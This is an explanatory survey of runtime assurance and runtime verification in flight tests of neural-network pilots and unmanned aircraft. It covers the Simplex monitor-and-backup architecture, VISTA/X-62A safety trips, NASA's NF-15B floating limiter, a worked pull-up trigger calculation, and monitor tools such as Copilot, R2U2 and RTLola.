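# Runtime assurance in flight tests of AI pilots and autonomous unmanned aircraft

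## Runtime assurance and the safety layers of a flight test

Runtime assurance is a way to fly with a controller that nobody has proved safe. A simpler system that engineers trust runs alongside this primary controller. It checks whether the vehicle is about to break a limit and, if so, replaces or adjusts the controller's commands. The primary controller may be a neural network, conventional software or a human pilot. Test aircraft have carried such systems since the 1990s, many of them to keep conventional flight software or human pilots within limits.

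DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced in July 2026 that an F-16 had flown from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida that summer under the control of an AI agent, a trained neural-network program. A pilot in the cockpit could move between human and AI control with one switch. The programme manager, James Valpiani, said that many hard questions remained about how far anyone could trust combat AI. In an interview with The Air Current, Bill Gray, chief test pilot of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, called the agents that had earlier flown the school's X-62A "completely unproven robots". Safety trips on more than 200 limits could automatically disengage those agents.

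### Why a neural network fails the usual checks

In commercial aviation, a failure that breaks a stringent safety constraint must be "extremely improbable", which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) puts at one in a billion flight hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to log that many hours, and retraining its neural network would restart the count. Autonomous control systems could require hundreds of billions of hours, according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), a safety analysis from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

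The main evidence for airborne software has always come from how it was developed and tested, not from flying hours. Under DO-178C, the standard that governs it, developers write requirements, trace the code back to them, and test against them. They then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised, because untested code may do something unintended. Cofer (2020) explained in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that this process doesn't work for a trained network because nothing in its source code traces to a requirement. The network's behaviour depends on its numerical weights. The code around them does little more than multiply and add, so a handful of tests can run every line and reveal almost nothing about how the network will respond to the next input.

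Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that no finite set of tests can certify a neural network over a large input space. Mathematical proof works only on small networks. A tool called Reluplex proved ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size. Christensen and colleagues studied an existing method, the Safety Net, that guarantees the output at every point of a grid. Engineers compare the network with a complete table of correct answers and store the entries it gets wrong in a lookup table that overrides it. In the best configurations, the networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries. The method can't be used for dogfights because, unlike collision avoidance, they have no complete table of correct answers computed in advance.

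SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two standards bodies, were drafting a joint guideline for machine learning in August 2025 and aimed to publish it in June 2026. Runtime assurance is an alternative to verifying the network itself. If the monitor and backup can keep the aircraft within its limits whatever the primary controller commands, engineers have to verify only those parts, and they need not repeat the work each time someone retrains the agent.

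### The parts, and one switching cycle

The oldest and simplest version of runtime assurance is called the Simplex architecture. A primary controller carries out the task, while a monitor checks whether the vehicle is about to break a limit. A backup controller provides a trusted response, often a single fixed manoeuvre, and decision logic chooses which controller's command reaches the control surfaces. The literature uses a dozen other names for these parts ("advanced" and "reversionary" controller are common), but their roles are the same.

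Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between the constraint set, all states in which no limit is currently broken, and the safe set, the smaller group of states from which the vehicle can keep respecting the limits forever, given what its brakes or wings can do. A car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no driver could prevent the crash. A monitor has to act before the vehicle leaves the safe set, because waiting until the edge of the constraint set would be too late.

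Take an agent flying a jet above an altitude floor. One cycle, repeated many times a second, goes like this:

1. The agent reads the sensors and issues a command, say to push the nose further down.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be one time step later if it obeyed.
3. From that predicted state the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre. It checks that no point on the path breaks a limit, and that the path ends somewhere the aircraft can remain, such as a holding circle.
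4. If both checks pass, the decision logic lets the agent's command through. If either fails, it sends the backup controller's command instead.
5. The backup controller flies until a release condition holds, and the agent gets control back.

The logic checks each command before the aircraft executes it, and accepts the command only if the backup manoeuvre would still work afterwards. This guarantees that the aircraft can still recover when a command is rejected, because the previous cycle already confirmed that the backup manoeuvre would work from its current state.

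In step 5, an unlatched design returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, which can make the two controllers switch rapidly back and forth at the boundary and wear out the actuators. A latched design keeps the backup controller in charge until a separate condition is met. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), whose primary controller is a human pilot, latches until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. In May 2016, a student over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was still shouting over the radio when the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

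Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, at NASA's Langley Research Center, proved the switching argument in a theorem prover while treating the primary controller as a black box. Their rule has three conditions:

- The vehicle starts within its limits, and in a state where either the monitor's test passes or the backup can take over.
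- Between two checks the primary controller cannot break a limit, and whenever a check fails it leaves the vehicle in a state the backup can handle.
- From any such state the backup keeps the limits for as long as it runs.

A fourth condition is that the backup may hand control back only when the monitor's original test passes again. The proof also determines how often the monitor must run its check. In an example with one drone following another, the attempt to prove safety showed that the time between checks cannot exceed the difference between the drones' highest and lowest speeds divided by the follower's braking rate. This result is about models, and no aircraft flew in the study.

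A hard switch takes all control from the primary controller at once, which is a drawback if the test is meant to explore flight near the limit. A safety filter changes the command only as far as safety requires. One kind solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the command closest to the primary controller's that satisfies a safety condition. The condition limits how fast the margin to the boundary may shrink, and the permitted rate falls to zero as the margin does. Another kind mixes the primary command with the backup manoeuvre. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) set the mix with a number between 0 (the pilot's command passes unchanged) and 1 (the backup takes over). They tested this filter on the X-62A with a human pilot, not an AI, as the primary controller. Filters intervene more smoothly than switches, but they usually require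 more computation and more mathematics to verify, and even a filter that blends commands needs a backup manoeuvre.

### A pull-up, worked through

Suppose the aircraft is descending at 30 degrees at 200 m/s, and the backup manoeuvre is a 5 g pull-up that takes effect one second after the monitor triggers it. How far above the floor must the monitor trigger the pull-up?

During the delay the aircraft keeps descending at 200 × sin 30°, or 100 m/s, and loses 100 m. Then it pulls. At 5 g the wings produce five times the aircraft's weight, but gravity takes back about one, so roughly 4 g is left to bend the flight path upward. The path is an arc of radius 200² / (4 × 9.81), about 1,020 m. Turning through 30 degrees on that arc costs 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or 137 m of height, and takes some 2.7 seconds. The total is 237 m, call it 240. In general, for speed v, descent angle γ, delay t and a pull-up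 of n times gravity:

height lost = v t sin γ + v² (1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1) g)

The formula assumes constant speed and a pull-up that reaches full strength the moment the delay ends. Changing the delay or the pull-up moves the trigger:

| Delay | Pull-up | Lost in the delay | Lost in the pull-up | Minimum trigger height above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5 g | 100 m | 137 m | 237 m |
| 2 s | 5 g | 200 m | 137 m | 337 m |
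| 1 s | 4 g | 100 m | 182 m | 282 m |
| 1 s | 3 g | 100 m | 273 m | 373 m |
| 2 s | 3 g | 200 m | 273 m | 473 m |

Each extra second of delay adds 100 m to the height lost, however hard the aircraft can pull. Pulling 3 g instead of 5 g doubles the height lost in the pull-up, because it halves the acceleration left after gravity. The delay includes the wait for the monitor's next check, the computation, and the time to roll the wings level if the aircraft is banked.

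Triggering at 1,000 m would deny the primary controller airspace it could have used safely, and a human pilot would switch the system off. One pilot interviewed about Auto GCAS thought a single false activation would be enough for that. Its developers measured pilots' tolerance in a 1995 study in which pilots dived at the ground and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable. From the pilots' timing, the developers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. In the example above, the aircraft descends 150 m in 1.5 seconds, so the trigger should be between about 237 m and 387 m above the floor, a narrow band for a fast jet.

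### What the guarantee rests on

The proof covers a model of the aircraft, and it carries over to the real one only under certain assumptions.

The monitor needs correct sensor data. If the altitude reading is 50 m too high, the aircraft in the example descends through the floor while the monitor records a successful recovery. A failed inertial navigation system could even make a ground-avoidance system roll the aircraft inverted and pull towards the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors its own supporting systems and does not activate when one of them has failed. This prevents a wrong manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection.

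The monitor needs a sufficiently accurate vehicle model. If the model assumes 5 g but the aircraft manages only 4 g, the aircraft loses an extra 45 m of altitude. Designers can add a buffer or have the monitor predict the range of possible paths under bounded disturbances such as wind. Both methods make the monitor intervene at a higher altitude, which leaves the primary controller less room. The guarantee no longer holds if a disturbance exceeds the assumed bounds.

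The backup must work from the state in which it takes over. Auto GCAS does not start its manoeuvre during aerial refuelling, at very high angles of attack or at too low a speed, because the pull-up could then do harm. Cofer raised the harder question of whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are simpler to verify than the network. They clearly can for an altitude floor, but if a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images, the monitor needs an independent estimate of where the centreline is, and producing that estimate is a good part of the original problem. Cofer used satellite positioning, inertial measurements and conventional image processing for it, because they have different weaknesses.

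Last, a monitor works only if someone has anticipated the hazard. One with an altitude floor and a geofence (a virtual boundary around the permitted airspace) does not protect against a second aircraft. In an Air Force Research Laboratory analysis, Hobbs and colleagues tried to list every hazard of a hypothetical test named Have Leash, in which a neural network would bring one aircraft into formation with another. They identified six hazards, from lost separation to lost test data, and fourteen common causes, including satellite-navigation dropout and a distracted pilot, though no analysis can show that such a list is complete. Some dangers were hard to express as a fixed limit. For example, crossing the lead aircraft's jet wash quickly may be harmless, but lingering in it is not, so they left such conditions to the network's training and the pilot's judgement.

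Runtime assurance also adds parts that can fail, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against it in their tutorial when a simple controller would be enough. Engineers who use it still need some confidence in the primary controller.

### The layers around it

For these reasons a flight test does not stake everything on one monitor. From the inside out, the usual layers are:

- Training: the agent practises in simulation, where breaking a limit costs it reward or ends the episode.
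- Command limits: software clips each command to the range the aircraft accepts, although a series of permitted commands can still fly it into the ground.
- Onboard monitor: runtime assurance, sometimes in two stages, with a safety filter working inside a wider set of safety trips.
- Safety pilot or remote pilot: a person whose job is to take control when the automatic layers miss something.
- Test rules: the team fixes the weather, the altitudes and each test point (one planned manoeuvre or condition) beforehand, and the control room can call a halt.
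- Flight termination: if all else fails on an aircraft with nobody aboard, the team ends the flight deliberately, for example by cutting power, to protect people on the ground.

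## Variable-stability aircraft and safety trips, 1990s to 2021

A variable-stability aircraft is an aircraft whose computers make it handle like a different one. When the pilot moves the stick, a computer calculates how the other aircraft would respond and moves the control surfaces to produce the same response. Engineers use these aircraft to test a new design's control software in flight before they build the new aircraft, and test pilot schools use them to show students what a bad design feels like to fly.

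The simplest method feeds a measurement back to a control surface. Suppose a gust raises the nose by a small angle α. The airframe's natural stability produces a pitching acceleration Mα, which in a stable aircraft pushes the nose back down. Deflecting the tail by δ adds a further Nδ. If the computer always sets δ = kα, then

pitching acceleration = (M + kN) α

and by choosing k the engineers can make the aircraft more stable than it really is, or unstable. In a 2001 presentation on one such aircraft, Thurling and Landers (2001), in *VISTA*, worked out feedback that would give an F-16 the pitch response of HiMAT, a 3,163-pound NASA research drone. They also described model following, in which the computer simulates the target aircraft during the flight and drives the host to match it.

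The US Air Force flew two older in-flight simulators in the 1990s, the NT-33A jet and a converted transport called the Total In-Flight Simulator. The transport already had one cockpit for the simulation and another for safety, according to Weingarten's (2004) contract report, *Flight and Aerospace Research*. Their successor was the NF-16D VISTA (Variable-stability In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft), an F-16 that the Air Force took from the production line for modification. It first flew on 9 April 1992. VISTA made 95 flights with a thrust-vectoring nozzle, followed by 63 flights between July 1994 and January 1995 to test its simulation system.

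VISTA's early customers used it to test conventional software. In 1996 it flew with the F-22's control laws, the rules that turn stick movements into control-surface movements. The tests included landing approaches with simulated engine and hydraulic failures. According to the journalist Warwick, the plan included a "blind" evaluation by two pilots unfamiliar with the F-22, in case pilots who had spent hundreds of hours in its simulator had stopped noticing its faults. Also in 1996, a "self-designing" controller re-estimated the aircraft's behaviour in flight during a simulated loss of one horizontal tail, and the aircraft handled well enough to land. In 1998 VISTA imitated the X-38, a NASA test vehicle with no pilot aboard.

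The Air Force Research Laboratory, which operated VISTA, decided in 1999 to stop running test aircraft. A plan to transfer VISTA to its contractor failed because nobody would provide liability insurance for a test F-16. The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base took over the aircraft in October 2000.

### The original computer stays in place

The pilot evaluating the experimental software sits in VISTA's front cockpit and does not need to be qualified to fly an F-16. The safety pilot, who is the pilot in command, sits in the rear cockpit and has all the primary aircraft controls.

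The simulation system runs on separate computers, which in 2001 used 233 MHz Pentium processors. Their commands reach the control surfaces through the F-16's original flight control computer, which still holds the ordinary F-16 control laws. Either the safety pilot or automatic monitors can switch back to those laws. The primary controller is therefore the experimental software and any pilot flying through it, while the backup is the ordinary control laws with the safety pilot at the controls.

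Calspan's *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005), a data sheet from the company that supported the aircraft, calls the automatic part the VISTA Integrity Monitor. It is quad-redundant, meaning that four channels do the same job so that one failure does not remove the protection. The simulation computers don't need this redundancy because the aircraft can always do without them. Engineers can therefore change their software without extensive verification, and Thurling and Landers report that the aircraft can be ready to fly less than an hour after a change.

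Having a pilot aboard also simplified tests of software meant for uncrewed aircraft. These tests needed no flight termination system, and a mistake in mission planning did not have to end the programme. In exchange, experiments had to stay inside a flight envelope slightly smaller than the basic F-16's, with load limits of +6.8 and −2.44 g.

### A safety trip in order

The monitors check more than 200 limits throughout an experiment. In their analysis of the hypothetical Have Leash test, Hobbs and colleagues gave examples of what such a system may check: airspeed, angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), sideslip, roll rate, vertical and sideways loads, and how far and how fast each control surface moves. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the safety trip disengages the experimental controller. The system then stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to the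 safety pilot.

Gray, the school's chief test pilot, found the experience "disconcerting". He told The Air Current that after a safety trip, "things still look like they're going bad initially", and the pilot almost has to take a breath before things slowly improve.

The delay occurs because the aircraft keeps its momentum after the controller disengages. If the nose is rising at 20 degrees a second when the trip occurs, and the restored control laws take half a second to slow it steadily to a stop, the nose rises another 5 degrees in that time. The angle of attack and the load may rise with it. A trip set at the structural limit would therefore come too late, which is one reason for the reduced envelope.

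Gray was confident enough in the trips to class every test flight of the AI agents as "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than flying an F-16 normally. But the margin can rule out flying right at a limit, which is why Singletary and colleagues built their filter.

### A neural network in NASA's NF-15B

In the 2000s NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center, also at Edwards, faced the momentum problem in an aircraft that carried an actual neural network. The aircraft, an NF-15B, was a heavily modified F-15 with extra control surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wings. NASA wanted to know whether a neural network could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft.

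A human pilot flew the NF-15B throughout. Conventional software turned the stick movements into surface commands, and the network added corrections in roll, pitch and yaw. Unlike the agents that later flew the X-62A, which were trained beforehand, the network learned during the flight, adjusting its weights to reduce the difference between the aircraft's actual and desired responses. In an earlier F-15 experiment, described in *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System*, a network estimated the aircraft's stability and control characteristics, and a separate control law used those estimates.

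The network ran on a single, non-redundant research computer connected to a four-channel flight control system. This simplified the installation, but a fault in the computer could send a control surface hard over, moving it rapidly to one side and holding it there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, treated this as the worst case. The pilots required that no disengagement jolt the aircraft by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from steady flight.

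The first monitor worked much like VISTA's trips. It checked quantities such as angle of attack, roll rate, acceleration and altitude against fixed limits. If the aircraft exceeded one, the monitor disengaged the network and restored the conventional control laws. This proved inadequate in simulation. When engineers injected a hard-over command in pitch, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. With a hard-over command in roll, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did not act, although the engineers judged the response unacceptable.

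They added a second monitor, the floating limiter, which checked the network's commands before the aircraft had time to respond. It worked as follows:

1. The limiter places a window around the network's current command. Inside it, the command may change as fast as the actuators can move.
2. The window drifts slowly to re-centre itself on the command. A gradual correction for a damaged tail can therefore grow large, while a sudden one runs into the edge.
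3. At the edge, the limiter lets the command move only as fast as the window drifts. It also tells the network to stop learning and starts a timer.
4. If the command stays at the edge for 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the limiter disengages the network.
5. A command beyond a fixed outer boundary causes an immediate disengagement.

Step 3 resembles a safety filter, since it reduces a command without removing the controller, and steps 4 and 5 are safety trips. The designers kept the window narrow until they injected a simulated failure, then widened it so that the network could make the large corrections it was designed to make. Dead zones also stopped the network from adapting to trivial errors, and caps on its weights limited how much it could learn. Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, called the arrangement a "limited authority system".

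Larson and colleagues simulated hard-over commands with the floating limiter on and off:

| Simulated failure before the hard-over command | Limiter | Peak vertical load | Peak sideways load | Load on the forward fuselage, as a share of its design limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canard feedback reversed to half strength | Off | 11 g | 2.5 g | Over 200% |
| Canard feedback reversed to half strength | On | About 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Under 80% |
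| Left tail surface locked | Off | 8.5 g | 1.75 g | Over 150% |
| Left tail surface locked | On | About 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Under 80% |

Steady flight is 1 g, so a peak of 2.5 g met the pilots' requirement. In a few simulations, the limiter disengaged the network too soon, almost immediately after it was engaged. Those runs used pre-programmed stick movements, and the problem disappeared when the engineers instead replayed recordings of a human pilot, who compensated for the failure.

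The network flew in 2006. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues reported in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that the floating limiter caused no nuisance trips in normal flying and a few disengagements in aggressive flying. Pilots also disengaged the system on purpose during 3 g turns and rolls, and the aircraft barely reacted. The evidence that the limiter could contain a hard-over command came from simulation, not from these flights.

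The team tried to add a model of structural loads to the flight control computer as another monitor, but it needed too much memory, and they later concluded that it would not have been accurate enough anyway. Instead, they flew only where the predicted worst-case load was within 70% of the design limit, and the control room monitored the loads during the flight. A few aileron loads still reached 84% of that limit.

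It is less clear whether the network helped the pilots. With the canard failure, one pilot rated the handling in formation flight as good as the undamaged aircraft's, while the other found some tasks better and some worse. With a locked tail surface, the network made the aircraft much more prone to pilot-induced oscillation in pitch, in which the pilot's corrections sustain or amplify the motion they are meant to stop. One pilot rated sideways control in precise formation flying 7 on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). No limiter could have prevented this, because a network can make an aircraft unpleasant to fly without issuing any command that looks dangerous. An improved adaptive controller later outperformed this network in flight, according to Burken, Hanson and colleagues in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*.

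### From NF-16D to X-62A

The Air Force redesignated VISTA the X-62A on 14 June 2021, as Casem (2021), in *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A, paves way for Skyborg autonomous flight tests*, reported. Skyborg was an Air Force Research Laboratory programme to develop autonomy for uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside piloted ones. Gray said on the Edwards Air Force Base page about the aircraft that the school had found uses its designers never imagined and was "running into frustrating limitations". The upgrade then under way had three main software parts:

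- The VISTA Simulation System, from Calspan, runs the experimental flight dynamics and control laws, and connects them to the aircraft. The upgrade replaced the old version.
- The Model Following Algorithm, from Lockheed Martin, makes the X-62A reproduce the motion of a chosen aircraft model.
- The System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), also from Lockheed Martin, lets outside software do the flying. According to Breaking Defense (2023), it can host autonomy software from different organisations. It relays the aircraft's state to that software and converts the commands that come back.

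The new simulation system first flew on 20 September 2022. The engineers had replaced almost everything an agent would use, but Calspan (2022) stressed that the new system still ran alongside the original flight control computer and relied on the aircraft's unmodified safety systems. The safety pilot could disengage it, and so could the aircraft if it detected an unsafe command.

The safety trips suited neural networks because they had never depended on understanding how the controller worked. The test pilot school had also let almost a thousand students and staff fly aircraft deliberately set up to handle badly over two decades, so it had long practice in taking back control.

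But an agent can stay within all those limits and still fly badly, for example by turning the wrong way in a dogfight or flying smoothly straight at another aircraft. In Have Leash, Hobbs and colleagues therefore assigned collision avoidance and the geofence to a separate safety filter, with the safety pilot as a backup for both. The filter had to work within the thresholds of the safety trips. In Have Raider, an earlier Test Pilot School project, VISTA carried a conventional autonomous controller for joining formation and an automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions. The collision system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was responsible for preventing collisions.

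## Runtime monitors generated from temporal logic, from 2010

VISTA's safety trips compare readings with limits. Other requirements involve time, for example that an aircraft must start to climb within ten seconds of a command. A program that checks such a rule has to record the command, count the seconds and handle a second command that arrives in the meantime, and a programmer can make a mistake in any of these steps.

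Pike, Wegmann and colleagues (2012), in *Copilot*, described an incident in which the software for managing sensor faults was faulty. In August 2005 the autopilot of a Boeing 777 leaving Perth made sudden, large changes to the aircraft's pitch and speed. An accelerometer had failed earlier, and the software had switched to a backup. When the backup failed too, the software switched back to the first accelerometer, because its designers had assumed that the two would never be broken at the same time.

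Engineers can write the requirement in a formal language, in which each sentence has exactly one meaning, and have a program generate the monitor's code from it. This approach, called runtime verification, supplies the monitor of a runtime assurance system but not the backup controller.

### From an English sentence to a verdict

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic, which deals with statements that are true or false now. "Always p", written □p, means that p is true at every moment from now on. "Eventually p", written ◇p, means that p is true now or at some later moment. With a time bound, ◇[0,10 s] p means that p is true at some moment in the next ten seconds.

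Take the requirement "after a climb command, the climb rate becomes positive within 10 seconds". As a formula it reads:

□ (climb command → ◇[0,10 s] climb rate > 0)

Whenever there is a climb command during the flight, the climb rate must be above zero at some point in the next ten seconds.

Writing the formula settles questions that the English leaves open. An aircraft that is already climbing when the command arrives satisfies the formula at once, and so does one that climbs for a single reading and then sinks again. Engineers who want a sustained climb could require ◇[0,10 s] □[0,3 s] climb rate > 0, which means that the aircraft must start climbing within ten seconds and keep climbing for three. Perez (2023) gave a similar requirement in a NASA talk: the autopilot had to restore the airspeed "in less than 10 seconds". Unlike "within 10 seconds", that wording excludes a recovery at exactly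 ten seconds.

In this example, a monitor for the original formula reads the sensors once a second. The table omits some seconds, but the climb rate is never positive in the omitted seconds between a command and its verdict.

| Second | Climb command | Climb rate (ft/min) | Verdict on the latest command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | −200 | No command yet |
| 3 | Yes | −150 | Undecided, 10 s left |
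| 6 | No | −40 | Undecided, 7 s left |
| 9 | No | +60 | Satisfied |
| 20 | Yes | −100 | Undecided, 10 s left |
| 25 | No | −80 | Undecided, 5 s left |
| 30 | No | −30 | Violated |

The monitor can decide the first command after six seconds, because one positive reading is enough. The second takes the full ten seconds, because until then the aircraft could still have started to climb. Because the formula begins with "always", the violation at second 30 makes the rule false for the whole flight, but no monitor could have declared it true before the flight ended.

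Engineers can avoid the undecided state by rewriting the rule to refer only to past data. The monitor then raises an alarm if a climb command came ten seconds ago and no reading since has been positive. This check needs only the last eleven readings and gives a definite answer every second, but it doesn't warn that the ten-second limit is approaching.

### Copilot, FRET and Ogma

Copilot is a language for writing monitors. NASA began funding it in 2008, and the software company Galois and the National Institute of Aerospace developed it. An engineer describes the monitor as a set of streams, which are sequences with one new value per time step. At each step the monitor samples the flight software's variables, updates its streams and calls a trigger function if a stream shows a violation. The compiler turns the streams into C code that uses fixed memory and constant time per step, so the monitor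 can run in a reserved slot without delaying the flight software. Copilot measures time only in steps. At two readings a second, the ten seconds in the climb rule become twenty steps, so an engineer who changes the sampling rate must also change the monitor.

Copilot first flew in August 2010 on a radio-controlled aircraft in Smithfield, Virginia, according to Galois' *Copilot*, the company's account of the project. Pike and colleagues described the experiments in detail. They fitted an Edge 540, a subscale model of an aerobatic aircraft, with five pitot tubes, which measure the air pressure used to calculate airspeed. Four small processors each read one tube of their own and one that all four shared, 16 times a second. The monitors then compared the readings:

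1. Each monitor sends its readings to the other three, and passes on the readings it receives from them.
2. It now has three versions of every other processor's reading, one direct and two relayed, and takes the majority. This deals with a faulty processor that sends different values to different receivers.
3. It discards the highest and lowest values and averages what remains.

The team flew this arrangement five times, each time having one processor send random, conflicting values. They also blocked some of the tubes with a cap and adhesive tape. The three good processors still reached a correct pressure value with one or two of the five tubes blocked, but agreed on a wrong one with three blocked. One processor logged the results on a memory card for analysis after the flight. The monitor took about 200 lines of Copilot, which compiled to nearly 4,000 lines of C.

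On three more flights, a Copilot monitor read the messages of a conventional autopilot in real time and extracted the aircraft's position. The track from one flight had a staircase shape because the satellite-navigation receiver had lost tracking and was updating too slowly. Another monitor searched for "ghost packets", stretches of data that look like a valid message but nobody sent. After a radio dropout, an autopilot could mistake one for a command. The monitor found 32 ghost packets in 660 megabytes of recordings from ground tests with the autopilot hardware.

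These were research flights. The team never argued to NASA's flight safety officials that the monitors reduced a hazard, according to *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* (Goodloe, Scott and Perez, 2024). Flight engineers found Copilot too clumsy to use, and the team eventually rewrote most of it. NASA engineers then asked whether it could protect drones against unsafe mode changes and loss of separation. Monitors that do this count as critical flight software, so safety officials have to approve them.

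Two other NASA tools help engineers produce the monitors. FRET translates requirements written in a restricted form of English into temporal logic. An engineer would write the climb rule as something like "in flight mode, when climb_command, the aircraft shall within 10 seconds satisfy climb_rate > 0". Ogma turns the resulting formula into a Copilot monitor and generates the code that connects the monitor to the flight software. A mistake in that code could be as harmful as one in the monitor.

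Someone still has to write the restricted English correctly. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) follows one requirement through these tools as part of a plan to monitor ICAROUS, NASA's onboard safety software for drones. The original requirement told the aircraft to stay "at least 250 ft horizontally or 50 ft vertically" from an intruder. The FRET version required the horizontal distance to be greater than 250 or the vertical distance to be greater than 50. An aircraft at exactly 250 feet and the same altitude therefore meets the original requirement but violates the FRET version. This error is harmless because it makes the requirement slightly stricter, but no later step would correct a harmful one.

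The code generator can also be wrong. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks each generated program against its Copilot description. It proves that the two start in matching states, and that if they match before a step, they still match after it and call the same triggers. During development, the tool exposed several bugs in Copilot, all since fixed. In one, the generated sign function returned 1 for zero instead of 0. A monitor that used this function to test for a positive climb rate would have classified level flight as a climb.

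Drones at NASA's Langley Research Center have flown with monitors checked by CopilotVerifier. The monitors were designed to warn of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a satellite-navigation signal. To justify flying them, the team supplied CopilotVerifier's proof, along with randomised tests of memory use, running time and crashes. Scott and colleagues describe this evidence but don't report the monitors catching a dangerous mode change in flight.

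### R2U2: separate hardware and a diagnosis

A Copilot monitor usually shares a computer with other software. R2U2, developed by a team that included researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with reconfigurable circuits. R2U2 can read the aircraft's data but cannot write to the flight computer, so adding it does not alter certified software or its timing.

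In *Towards Real-time, On-board, Hardware-supported Sensor and Software Health Management*, Schumann, Rozier and colleagues (2013) generated two monitors from each formula. One gives a verdict of true, false or "maybe" at every clock tick and tracks the time left. The other gives only final verdicts, as soon as the data allow. In the climb example, the first monitor would output "maybe" at second 25 with five seconds left, so other software could prepare a response before the deadline.

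A violated rule may mean that the aircraft is misbehaving or that a sensor is broken. R2U2 therefore passes the verdicts and other sensor data to a Bayesian network, a model that calculates how probable each explanation is. One such network judges the health of two altimeters. Before any readings, the laser altimeter has a 70% chance of being healthy and the barometric one 90%. A healthy altimeter always shows correctly whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, and a broken one is right half the time. (The model states this for the barometer, and the calculation below assumes the same for the laser.) Suppose the inertial sensors and the barometer indicate a climb, but the laser indicates a descent:

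| | If the aircraft is climbing | If it is descending |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before any readings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inertial sensors indicate a climb | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Barometer indicates a climb | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Laser indicates a descent | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.0499 | 0.0021 |

The aircraft is almost certainly climbing, since 0.0499 is 96% of the total of 0.052. The laser can be healthy only in the second column, where that case contributes 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.7, or 0.00175. Dividing by the total gives a 3% chance that the laser is healthy, down from 70%. The chance that the barometer is healthy rises slightly, to 91%.

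Schumann and colleagues tested R2U2 on recorded flight data from NASA's Swift, an electric unmanned aircraft based on a sailplane, with a 13-metre wingspan. One rule required the aircraft to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of the take-off command, and the monitor confirmed that the rule held throughout the recording. The team tested the altimeter network on data from a flight in which the laser altimeter failed. A version of the Bayesian unit with seven parallel computing blocks needed 2.5 kilobytes of memory and 22.5% of the chip's logic. *R2U2 monitoring and diagnosis of security threats* (Moosbrugger and colleagues, 2017) later extended the method to detecting and diagnosing attacks on a drone's systems.

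### RTLola and the German Aerospace Center's helicopter

RTLola, from Saarland University, describes monitors as streams, like Copilot, but can also handle sensors that report at different rates and calculate statistics over a sliding window of time. One of its rules raises a warning if, within five seconds, the satellite-navigation receiver reports fewer than nine satellites more than twelve times. Such a rule would be awkward to write with only "always" and "eventually".

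In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues prepared monitors for superARTIS, an unmanned helicopter of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) that can carry 85 kg. Before the planned flight test, they replayed old logs through the helicopter's control software at the original speed. In a log from a reconnaissance mission, the monitor detected all twelve crossings of the geofence. A second log came from an aircraft pushed by hand across an enclosed backyard, where reflected signals caused speed errors of up to 1.5 m/s. The monitor reported 113 violations by the satellite-navigation receiver and 36 disagreements between the receiver and the inertial sensors, many with the same cause.

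The monitors ran on an FPGA. Each of the three sets of rules needed less than 600 bytes of memory and at most about 2.1 watts, roughly what a small Raspberry Pi computer draws under load. Engineers can calculate these figures before the flight, so a monitor cannot run out of memory in the air.

The geofence rule checked whether the line between the aircraft's last two positions crossed the boundary, so it could raise an alarm only after the aircraft was outside, too late for a backup controller to keep it in. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by adding the distance to each side of the fence and an estimate of the time until a breach.

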